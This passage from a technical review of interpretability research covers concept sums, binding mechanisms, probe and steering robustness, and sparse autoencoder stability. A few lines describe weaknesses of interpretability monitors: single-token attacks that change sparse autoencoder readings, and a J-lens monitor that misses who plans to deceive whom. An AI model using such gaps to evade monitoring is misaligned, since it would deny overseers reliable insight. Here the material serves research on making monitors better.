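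Across three datasets, the sums explained about 40–60% of the variation (R²), compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. They first removed information unrelated to the concepts and rescaled the data so that a few large directions could not dominate the score. Without rescaling, the score can be very misleading. In one artificial example, the vectors contained no information about the second of two concepts, yet the raw R² was 0.991. Rescaling reduced it to 0.564, which is still high, so the comparison with the baseline is more informative than the score itself.

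They also measured the angles between changes, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average similarity was 0.53 to 0.55 for changes in the same concept and 0.09 to 0.12 for changes in different concepts. High dimension alone doesn't explain the low figure for different concepts, because the average in an untrained network was 0.32.

Probes trained on 10% of the combinations were also better at recognising concepts in unseen combinations when the model had a higher R². This fits the theory, but a correlation between models doesn't show that the sums cause the better generalisation, because models that are better overall may have both.

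The part for one concept can span more than one dimension. Parts for continuous or ordered concepts usually needed at most four dimensions, and often at most two. A curve representing sizes or positions can therefore be one term in a sum, as in the additive mixture of manifolds.

### What sums leave out

Some images contain the same concepts in different arrangements. If a network represents "cat on person" by adding the vectors for its parts, "person on cat" gets exactly the same vector:

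cat + on + person = person + on + cat

Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of concepts don't record which attribute belongs to which object or how objects relate in space. Their theorem covers recognising that two pictures both contain a person, but not telling the pictures apart if they differ only in those ways. The same problem arises with "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, because each pair has the same parts in a different order.

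A network could solve the problem through binding, a systematic way to record which role each thing has. It could instead use a separate, unrelated vector for each pairing, such as "cat on top" and "cat underneath". But 50,000 words in ten grammatical positions would then need 500,000 vectors, and learning about cats on top would teach the network nothing about cats underneath. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys the binding mechanisms that researchers have proposed.

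### Role-specific matrices

The first mechanism multiplies each vector by a matrix that depends on its role. If x is the thing on top and y is the thing underneath, the representation is

r = Ax + By

In the simplest case, A copies its input into the first half of a longer list and B copies its input into the second half. With cat = (1, 0) and person = (0, 1), "cat on person" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "person on cat" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). A and B can also write to the same entries. If they are random rotations of a high-dimensional space, Ax and By are nearly perpendicular, and a network can read both with some interference. Wattenberg and Viégas note that attention layers do something similar when they multiply information from another position by a matrix and add it to the residual stream.

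This code is still a sum, but the same concept now has a different vector in each role. A sparse autoencoder would probably learn both vectors as separate dictionary elements, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. Echo features could make steering harder. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's activation to the current one. Toxicity then has two directions, v for the current token and Av for the previous one. A probe trained on examples that end in a harmless word would find Av, but subtracting Av might have little effect if the network mostly uses v to choose the next word. Wattenberg and Viégas conjecture that this is why the best probe and the best steering vector for a concept often differ.

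### Tensor products

The second mechanism gives each role a vector of its own. In a tensor product representation, which Smolensky proposed in 1990, one multiplies every number in the vector for a thing (the filler) by every number in the vector for its role. This gives a table, and the representation of the whole is the sum of these tables:

M = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Let cat = (1, 0), person = (0, 1), top = (1, 0) and bottom = (1, 1). Each table has one row for each number in the filler and one column for each number in the role:

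| Table | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cat ⊗ top | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| person ⊗ bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| "cat on person" (their sum) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| person ⊗ top | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| cat ⊗ bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| "person on cat" (their sum) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

To find what is on top, we use the vector (1, −1), whose dot product with "top" is 1 and with "bottom" is 0. Taking its dot product with each row of the "cat on person" table gives 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1 and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, which is (1, 0), or "cat". For "person on cat", the same calculation gives (0, 1), or "person". This procedure, called unbinding, is exact if no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

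The tables quickly become large. Fillers with 1,000 dimensions and roles with 100 would need 100,000 numbers. Researchers therefore assume that the network flattens the table into a list and compresses it with a matrix W, adding an offset b:

h = W vec(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

With this step, tensor products are closely related to role-specific matrices. For a fixed role r, the vector W vec(f ⊗ r) depends linearly on the filler f, so it equals A f for some role-specific matrix A. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a suitable W can produce any set of such matrices, so the two mechanisms lead to the same predictions. Tensor products lead to extra predictions only when roles share structure, for example when the vector for "adjective of the subject" combines those for "adjective" and "subject".

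### Added binding vectors

A transformer has a separate activation for each token, so it doesn't have to put a whole scene into one vector. In "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", it could add one label vector to the activations for "Pete" and "jam" and a different one to those for "Ann" and "pie". To answer "Who loves pie?", it would find the name whose label matches the label on "pie". Feng and Steinhardt found evidence of such labels in language models and call them binding IDs.

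The labels work only while the activations stay separate. If we add all four activations together, swapping the labels on "jam" and "pie" leaves the total unchanged. The labels can also be hard to find with the usual tools, such as a probe or sparse autoencoder that looks for the same vector across many texts. Wattenberg and Viégas explain that a label may mean nothing outside its own text, since it only has to match its partner's label and differ from the others.

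### How language models retrieve bound words

Researchers had found that, with two or three pairs, models answer such questions by position. The model locates "pie" in the second pair and then retrieves the name from that pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this with longer lists on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion weights.

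They ran a model on two texts and copied the activation at the last token from the second run into the first. A shortened example shows how this separates three possible mechanisms:

- First text: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Second text: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

| Mechanism | What the copied activation contains | Answer to the first text |
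|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The word "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | tea |

The models mixed all three mechanisms. With 20 groups of words, position determined the answer near the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour in the middle. Most of its other errors there were near the right position, as if the position had become imprecise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this. The reflexive mechanism is necessary because a word's activation can only draw on that word and earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the activation for "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", so searching the names for a link to "tea" would fail.

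A simple model that combined the three mechanisms predicted the language models' output probabilities with 95% agreement, and leaving out any of them made it less accurate. The positional mechanism resembles a shared label. The lexical mechanism requires a word's activation to carry information about its partner, which is closer to a role-specific matrix. So language models don't seem to use only one of the proposed methods.

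### Whole sentences in one vector

Tensor products are a better candidate when one activation has to summarise a whole sentence. In 2024, Wattenberg and Viégas found mixed evidence that networks use them, with some signs in recurrent networks but largely negative results from a study of CLIP. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger evidence from seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

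The researchers chose the fillers and roles for a set of inputs, then learned the vectors, W and b that best reproduced the network's activations. They replaced each activation with the one computed from the formula and checked whether the network still gave the same output. In most cases its behaviour changed little. They also edited the activation for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

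In the most informative test, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the formula still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. If the model had an unrelated vector for each pairing of word and role, the formula could not have predicted the vector for "scientist" as subject. However, role-specific matrices would also pass this test, because each matrix applies to any word.

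In a companion study, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested the formula on sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula explained over 90% of the variation in models built to produce sentence embeddings. For ordinary language models, using activations from the full stop, they report only that it explained over 60%. A sum of 159 unrelated vectors, one for each word in each position, could fit these sentences at least as well, so the fit shows that the three positions contribute separately but is weak evidence for tensor products in particular.

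Interpretability tools may miss roles that are present in the activations. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) used sentences in which a person such as a doctor was either treating someone or receiving treatment, with the grammar varied so that word order didn't reveal the person's role. In three models from the Qwen and Gemma families, linear probes on the residual stream identified the role almost perfectly, including for pairs of people that were not in the training data. Probes restricted to the part of the activation that the J-lens reads did worse than probes on a random subspace of the same size. A monitor that used only the J-lens could therefore detect "model", "user" and "deceive" without showing who plans to deceive whom.

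### Where binding comes from

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found that training data mattered more for binding than the features of transformers that seem useful for it, such as attention. They trained small networks to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens. After an example such as "cup, hat, hat", the network had to complete "pen, fox" with "fox", and after "cup, hat, cup", with "pen".

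To test for an abstract representation of the roles, the researchers averaged the activations at the example's third token separately for the two patterns. They then subtracted one average from an activation, added the other, and counted how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. With 200 training examples it almost never switched, and with 100,000 it always did. The switch rate also rose with the number of different tokens, from 5% with 100 tokens to nearly 100% with 500.

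Networks could perform well without such a representation. When each token always had the same role in training, networks were still accurate on similar data, but the intervention had almost no effect. If the vocabulary was small, these networks also failed when the researchers reversed the tokens' roles.

Most versions of the transformer with architectural features removed still switched every time, and even plain MLPs showed the same signs of abstract roles. In a second task, which required networks to link objects with attributes, the diversity of the data again determined whether binding IDs appeared. Networks with small vocabularies first solved the pattern task without abstract roles, but developed these roles when training continued long after the networks had become accurate.

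## What makes a representation robust

A reading of a network's activations can be correct on the inputs that researchers used to find it and fail on others. The theorem on compositional generalisation assumed one kind of stability, that probes give the same answers whichever combinations researchers train them on. Researchers use the word "robust" for at least four properties, each of which needs its own test:

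- Transfer: a reading stays correct on new data and in new contexts. To test this, researchers fit a probe on some inputs, freeze it and score it on inputs of another kind.
- Resistance to attack: small changes to the input don't alter the reading. The test is to search for a tiny change that leaves the meaning alone but changes what the tool reports.
- Consistent effects: an intervention changes the output as intended, whatever the prompt. Researchers apply it to many prompts and count the failures.
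- Reproducibility: the same features return when researchers repeat the extraction with another dictionary size or another random seed, which sets the starting weights. The test is to match features between runs.

A representation can seem to lack robustness because of the network or because of the tool used to read it. If a probe for "Tuesday" stops working on French text, the network may store the concept differently in French. Or the network may encode it the same way in both languages, and the probe may have learned something that only accompanied Tuesday in the English examples.

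### A factuality direction that flips

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested transfer within a single conversation. They gave Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" together with each possible answer. From the activations at the answer token, they trained a linear probe to give factual answers a high score φ. They summarised its performance as

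margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

where the sum runs over the questions q. A negative margin means that the probe has the answers backwards.

The margin became negative when the conversation began by declaring an "opposite day", on which the model should answer wrongly. The probe might have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data and found a direction that worked with and without the opposite-day opening. They then replayed a published conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. The new probe's margin stayed roughly the same on general science questions but became negative on questions about consciousness, such as "Do you experience qualia?" A conversation in which the model ends up describing itself as a god had the same effect, and the right answers there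 are less open to dispute.

In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science fiction stories changed the scores much less. The flips were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

The flips may occur because the network's encoding of truth changes during the conversation. Alternatively, the direction may always have encoded something like "what this speaker would assert", in which case the encoding is stable and the label "factual" was wrong. The argument between two copies fits the second explanation well, and Lampinen and colleagues also favour a role-play account. To decide between the two, one could train a probe on many roles and test it on new ones. If it still separated true answers from false ones, the network would have a stable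 encoding that the earlier probe missed. The study covers only a few conversations, and because it read the activations after the answer, it doesn't show that the model uses this direction to choose its answer.

### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked sparse autoencoders on three language models by replacing or adding a single token. They used an automated method to search for the token that would cause the largest change in the most active dictionary elements. They measured this change by overlap, the share of the most active elements that two texts have in common. For each setting, they chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts, such as a harmful instruction and a harmless prompt, with an overlap below 30% (35% for the smallest model).

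In Gemma 2 9B, one token was enough to reduce a text's overlap with its original version to roughly 20–30%, about as low as for unrelated texts. A search aimed at a particular unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with that text. The search could also switch more than 60% of the individual elements the researchers had selected, and about 90% when the aim was to turn an element off.

The network's own encoding changed much less, at least for the concepts Li and colleagues checked. They trained linear probes on the models' activations to detect one broad property per dataset, such as whether a prompt was harmful. They tested each probe on 600 altered texts, where it missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than on the originals.

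Sparse autoencoders can be this sensitive because they keep only the elements with the highest readings. For example, an autoencoder might keep only the stronger of the vectors w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) from the triangle of features. For the activation (−1, 0.05), the readings are 0.54 and 0.46, so it keeps w₂. Changing the activation slightly, to (−1, −0.05), swaps the readings, so it keeps w₃ instead. A linear probe along the first axis reads −1 for both activations.

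However, an autoencoder always gives the same reading for the same activation, so the attacks must have changed the activations. The probes tested only four broad properties, so others may have changed. The texts were also only 5 to 30 tokens long, and one token such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Li and colleagues therefore had another language model replace single words with synonyms. These replacements left an overlap of 66–73%, depending on the model and dictionary, and never switched the selected elements. So even a harmless edit changes about 30% of the reading, but larger changes require a deliberate search. The larger changes matter most when the dictionary is used to monitor people who are trying to evade it.

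### Why steering fails on some prompts

In 2024, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that the effect of a steering vector varies greatly from one input to another, even among inputs like those used to build it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the reasons in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes. For each set, Braun took 250 questions, each with an answer y⁺ that shows the behaviour and an answer y⁻ that doesn't, and computed

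s = average of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

where a is the activation at the answer token in layer 13. Braun then added s to the activations for 500 other questions and measured how much this raised the score of y⁺ relative to y⁻.

The steering vectors worked on average, but they made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. Two measurements on the training activations predicted on which sets steering would work well.

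One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between s and the individual differences that it averages. If three questions give the differences (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), then s is (2, 0) and the agreement is 0.93. If they give (4, 0), (−1, 2) and (0, −2), then s is (1, 0) and the agreement is 0.18. Adding this s moves the second question's activation away from the desired answer, because the dot product of (−1, 2) and (1, 0) is −1.

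The other is how well s separates the two kinds of answer. After projecting the activations onto the line along s, Braun computed

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((v⁺ + v⁻)/2)

where m and v are the mean and variance for each kind. With means at 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups gives a d′ of 4, and a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1. In the second case, the groups overlap heavily.

Braun concludes that a single shift is too simple for many behaviours. This is plausible, since straight-line steering also fails when a concept lies on a curve, but low agreement alone isn't enough to determine the representation's shape. Braun also found directions that fully separated the two kinds of answer, even in sets where steering worked badly. However, these directions came from classifiers fitted to the same 1,000 activations, and in Llama's 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can separate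 almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

The study also compared seven ways to write the training prompts. Adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour made the individual differences agree much more closely in direction. With some of these prompts, ten examples gave nearly the same vector as 500, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 for most sets. Yet no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others, and all of them failed on 29–43% of questions. A steering vector can therefore be highly reproducible without having consistent effects. Directional agreement predicts which behaviours are easy to steer, but raising it by changing the prompts didn't make steering more reliable, perhaps because some of the agreement then comes from the instruction.

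### Good probes can be weak steering vectors

*Context Matters* (Agarwal, Navani and Barez, 2025) examined how linear probes and steering generalise across scenarios. According to Lee and colleagues, the study covered hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. Probing and steering both worked best near the middle of the network, but the best direction for one was not necessarily the best for the other, even within the same layer.

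*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a family of directions controlled by a number λ. When λ is small, the direction accounts for how activations vary within each class, and as λ grows, it approaches the plain difference between the class averages. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe's λ was at most a tenth of the best steering vector's. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21–64% of the steering effect of the plain difference at the same level of side effects.

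The model's own final readout, applied to an earlier layer, predicts steering better than a trained probe does. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored how accessible a concept is to this readout. Across 24 families of two-valued concepts, the rank correlation between this score and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The score depends on the weights the model uses to choose words, whereas a trained probe can use any pattern in the activations. This result is about how strong steering can be, not how consistent it is across prompts.

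An inconsistent effect isn't always a fault. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same dictionary element from many contexts in Gemma 2 2B and compared the resulting changes in the scores of output words. Few elements changed the scores in the same direction each time. For elements linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, the changes more often fell within a few dimensions. For elements linked to copying or following a rule from the prompt, the changes were mostly scattered. We should expect scattered changes from an element that helps copy a word, because the word differs between prompts. A fair test of consistency would check whether removing the element always disrupts copying, not whether it always makes the same words less likely.

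### Checking the intervention itself

Researchers need to know whether an intervention changed the right thing before they attribute an inconsistent effect to the representation. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this in BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The interventions were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without changing that of the nearer noun ("keys"). The study checked both with separate probes, trained on different data from the interventions.

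Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the probe's prediction for the target and the intended result. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the other probe's prediction, as a share of the largest possible change. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang defined for probes.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

Suppose an intervention is meant to make "boy" plural, and afterwards the probe assigns "plural" a probability of 0.8. Completeness is then 0.8. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the change is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 0.67 and reliability is 0.73.

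These are the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, sets a new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear, sets a new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Iterative null-space projection | Linear, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

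AlterRep and iterative null-space projection use the same linear classifiers, so the gap between their scores comes from how they use them. Canby and colleagues suggest that removing a concept, unlike swapping its value, has no natural target. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives a real sentence, but English has no noun without a number. The checking probes were therefore not trained on activations like those that removal produces, and part of the low score may be due to probe error. This is a problem for any test of use that deletes information, such as Harding's ablate intervention.

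No method was reliable in every layer. Non-linear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, possibly because BERT encodes grammatical number less linearly in its early layers. The experiment covered one small model and two properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M, where a new method was usually more reliable than AlterRep and FGSM.

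### Whether the same features return

Researchers compare two dictionaries by computing the cosine similarity between every element of one and every element of the other. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts an element as paired if its similarity to its best match exceeds 0.7. A stricter count includes only one-to-one matches that agree for both the encoder and the decoder.

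Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds often share few features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 elements on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. Autoencoders with the usual penalty on coefficients were more stable than the TopK kind, which keeps a fixed number k of elements active. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), stability depended strongly on k. After training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but almost none with k = 256.

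The same study used measurements from a single run to predict which features would return in other runs. Given one stable and one unstable feature, six measurements together ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% when using only how often each feature was active. How close other elements are to a feature was a good predictor by itself, which would make sense if many elements tile the same curve.

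Some apparent gains in stability come from how stability is tested. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the stability of archetypal autoencoders, which were designed to reduce instability, to the runs sharing their starting weights. Agreement between runs that start from the same weights is weak evidence that the data determine the result.

### Several valid descriptions, or noise

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features that the model "truly" uses. Low agreement between dictionaries needn't mean that they are wrong, because two of them can describe the same object in different coordinates. Suppose one run learns the elements (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

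(−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (2, 2, −1)/3

No element of the first set has a similarity above 0.67 with any element of the second, so a threshold of 0.7 finds no matches. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so we can write any weighted sum of one set's elements as a weighted sum of the other's. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports this pattern in real autoencoders, where the subspaces that features span recur even though the individual features often don't.

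Several kinds of evidence could distinguish equally valid descriptions from noise:

- Small groups of elements from different runs should span nearly the same subspace, and more closely than random groups do. The groups have to be small, because any two full dictionaries may span the entire activation space.
- On new activations, researchers should be able to calculate the part of the activation that one group describes from the coefficients of the other.
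- Removing the matching subspaces should change the network's output in the same way.
- More training data should reduce noise but leave a real choice between descriptions open. With k = 64 and k = 128, stability rose substantially with the amount of data, so some of the disagreement in shorter runs was probably due to too little training. With k = 256 it stayed near zero throughout, which could mean either that the choice is open or that a billion tokens isn't enough.

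Readable labels don't help here, because automated descriptions can score well even for networks with random weights.

Joshi and colleagues call a set of explanations that the available evidence can't distinguish an equivalence class. Researchers can claim only what all its members have in common. In the example, both dictionaries support the claim that the network uses this three-dimensional space, but not the claim that it has a separate variable along (1, 0, 0). Further experiments can make the class smaller. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. For the dictionaries, a similar test could be to intervene along each axis in turn. If moving along (1, 0, 0) changed only one aspect of the output, while moving along (−1, 2, 2)/3 changed several at once, the first dictionary would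 be the better description.

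## How researchers extract or train interpretable representations

An extraction method can only find features of the form it assumes. A sparse autoencoder describes every activation as a combination of directions, even if the network stores weekdays on a circle. This is one reason two autoencoders can give different but equally accurate descriptions of the same activations. Researchers can replace the assumption with one that fits the network better, or train a network whose features are easier to read from the start.

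### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

In its general form, training a sparse autoencoder minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λR(z), with z = ReLU(Wh + b)

As before, D contains the dictionary elements and z their strengths. The penalty R(z), often the sum of the strengths, discourages codes with many active elements. Every element has length one, because otherwise training could evade the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, trace this design back to the linear representation hypothesis. It has four assumptions built in:

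- Addition: an activation is a weighted sum of features.
- Single directions: a feature can vary only in strength.
- Sparsity: few features are active at once.
- Linear reading: one dot product, an offset and a threshold are enough to detect a feature.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a second model to predict the errors of an autoencoder for OpenLLaMA 3B from the autoencoder's features and products of those features. This removed 23% of the error, but linear terms contributed 95.5% of the improvement. Most of what the second model recovered was therefore additive, and a larger dictionary of features might have found it.

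The sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong a feature is. If the true strength is 1 and λ is 0.4, the estimate z that minimizes (1 − z)² + 0.4z is 0.8. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes several variants that control sparsity differently. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether an element is active and how strong it is. BatchTopK autoencoders apply the TopK limit to a whole batch of activations, so complex inputs can use more elements than simple ones. All of these variants still represent a feature as one direction. The researcher chooses the number of elements, so a dictionary with 65,536 elements is no evidence that the network has 65,536 features.

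Sparsity can't separate features that always occur together, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are always active together at strength 1. Together they always add (1, 1) to the activation. Representing this sum with two elements gives a sparsity penalty of 2, but using a single element that points halfway between them gives a penalty of only 1.41, so minimising the penalty favours merging the two features.

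For a circle, the penalty instead favours the splitting that Engels and colleagues used in their search. Four elements, pointing both ways along two axes, can reproduce all seven weekdays on a unit circle with an average penalty of 1.27. Using seven elements, one for each day, lowers the penalty to 1.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues worked out what sparse autoencoders can do with a concept manifold. An autoencoder captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of elements rebuilds every point on it, using no more elements than the number of dimensions the manifold spans. Otherwise it tiles the manifold with local detectors, much as certain cells in a rat's brain each respond to one part of a room. Tiling can take the form of shattering, in which each region has its own element, or dilution, in which many overlapping elements cover each region. For the circle of weekdays,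 the three outcomes might look like this:

| | Elements used | Active on Tuesday | Pattern of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | Both | Always active together |
| Shattering | 7 | One | Never active together |
| Dilution | 20 | Five, some of them shared with Monday or Wednesday | Some pairs together, others never |

They also proved a theorem about capture. Suppose the manifold lies in a flat k-dimensional subspace spanned exactly by k of the dictionary's elements, any two dictionary elements have a similarity below 1/(2k − 1), and the autoencoder reconstructs the manifold with little error. Then an idealised decoder, which searches the dictionary for the best sparse combination, captures the manifold with an error of the same order as the reconstruction error.

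These conditions are demanding. For a circle, k is 2, so all similarities must be below 1/3. Neighbouring elements in a shattered circle of weekdays have a similarity of 0.62, so the theorem applies only to dictionaries that don't tile the circle. The idealised decoder can also use negative coefficients, which a ReLU encoder can't produce. Non-negative combinations of two vectors fill only a wedge of the plane, so a standard autoencoder generally needs at least three elements to cover a whole circle. The theorem describes dictionaries that would allow capture, but training may not produce them.

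To test what autoencoders learn in training, Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic data from known shapes. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and straight segments, in a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 elements, varying the number that could be active at once from 3 to 25, and measured how well a small group of elements could rebuild each shape's contribution. The score was highest with about four active elements. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared elements, and with many more, several redundant elements responded to each point.

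The number of active elements matches the four shapes in each sum, but four elements are usually too few to capture the shapes fully. Four random shapes span about ten dimensions on average, so full capture would usually need about ten active elements. The peak shows only where small groups did best, which is a weaker result than full capture.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variation in the layer's activations. On average, adding elements kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well after their number exceeded the manifold's dimension, which is a sign of dilution. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some elements that responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. Describing any one of these elements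 would miss the curve of years they jointly encode.

Different autoencoders had few elements in common, but their coefficients arranged the points of any given manifold in much the same way. Some of the differences between dictionaries may therefore come from tiling the same curve differently. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also explains why steering with single elements is unreliable, since each element points to only one patch of the curve. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

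### Grouping elements by their activity

If an autoencoder has split a manifold among several elements, a researcher has to find out which elements belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped elements that point in similar directions. This works when neighbouring elements overlap, but it can miss related elements that don't. The two elements that capture a circle can be perpendicular, and if the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the directions for Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90.

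Bhalla and colleagues instead used the pattern of activity. They set sᵢ to 1 when element i is active and to −1 when it isn't, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ gᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of elements. gᵢ accounts for how often element i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two elements after controlling for all the others. For example, "January" and "snow" may be active together only because both tend to accompany "winter", in which case their coupling is zero. Elements that capture a manifold have positive couplings and elements that shatter it have negative ones, so ignoring the sign makes both kinds of group easy to see. Diluted groups are harder to find because their couplings have mixed signs. On the synthetic data, the groups were clearest with about 8 to 16 active elements.

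In a test on Llama, the researchers used labelled data to choose three elements each for colours, days and temperatures, then compared five measures of similarity. The Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one element is active when another is, but similarity of direction did not. The test was small, with only nine hand-picked elements, but the method also recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It found one new group, which seems to encode the degree of measurement error or imprecision in scientific text.

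In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report trying several ways of grouping elements in vision models, including Ising-style couplings, "without great success". Any such method also has difficulty with concepts that often occur together in the data, because their elements are active together without belonging to the same manifold.

### Dictionaries of subspaces

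Another option is to make the unit of the dictionary a small subspace. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the coefficients into blocks of, say, three and penalise the number of active blocks:

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ × (number of blocks with any non-zero coefficient)

Within an active block, the coefficients can take any values, positive or negative, so a single block can represent every day on a weekday circle. The length of the block's coefficient vector measures how strongly the concept is present, and the vector's position gives the concept's value. The new assumption is that each concept stays within a fixed subspace of a few dimensions.

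Fel and colleagues compared block-sparse dictionaries with a standard autoencoder on synthetic sums of lines and curves. The block-sparse dictionaries recovered the individual shapes with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for the autoencoder. Describing the activations of the vision model DINOv3 also took fewer bits with blocks. A large part of the saving comes from identifying which units are active. Picking out 10 of 1,000 three-element blocks takes about 78 bits, while picking out 30 of 3,000 separate elements takes about 239. The description was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions, and even when a block could use 16 dimensions, it used about three on average.

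They also revisited the curve detectors in InceptionV1, neurons that each respond to curves at certain orientations, and found that a single block covered every orientation. As the researchers rotated a curve through a full turn, 59% of the variation in the block's output went around a circle once, 18% went around twice and 12% three times. The part that goes around twice is the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, which explains why some families of curve neurons respond the same way to both. The experiments covered only vision and image-generation models, where shapes and positions may make such blocks unusually useful.

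Jerpelea and Ananthram tested one version of the method independently, on 64 straight and 64 curved synthetic features. They compared it with an autoencoder of equal size, with and without grouping its elements after training. These are the average R² values for recovering a feature:

| Method | Features occur independently | Features occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, single elements | 0.36 | 0.36 |
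| Sparse autoencoder, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Sparse autoencoder, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse dictionary | 0.77 | 0.77 |

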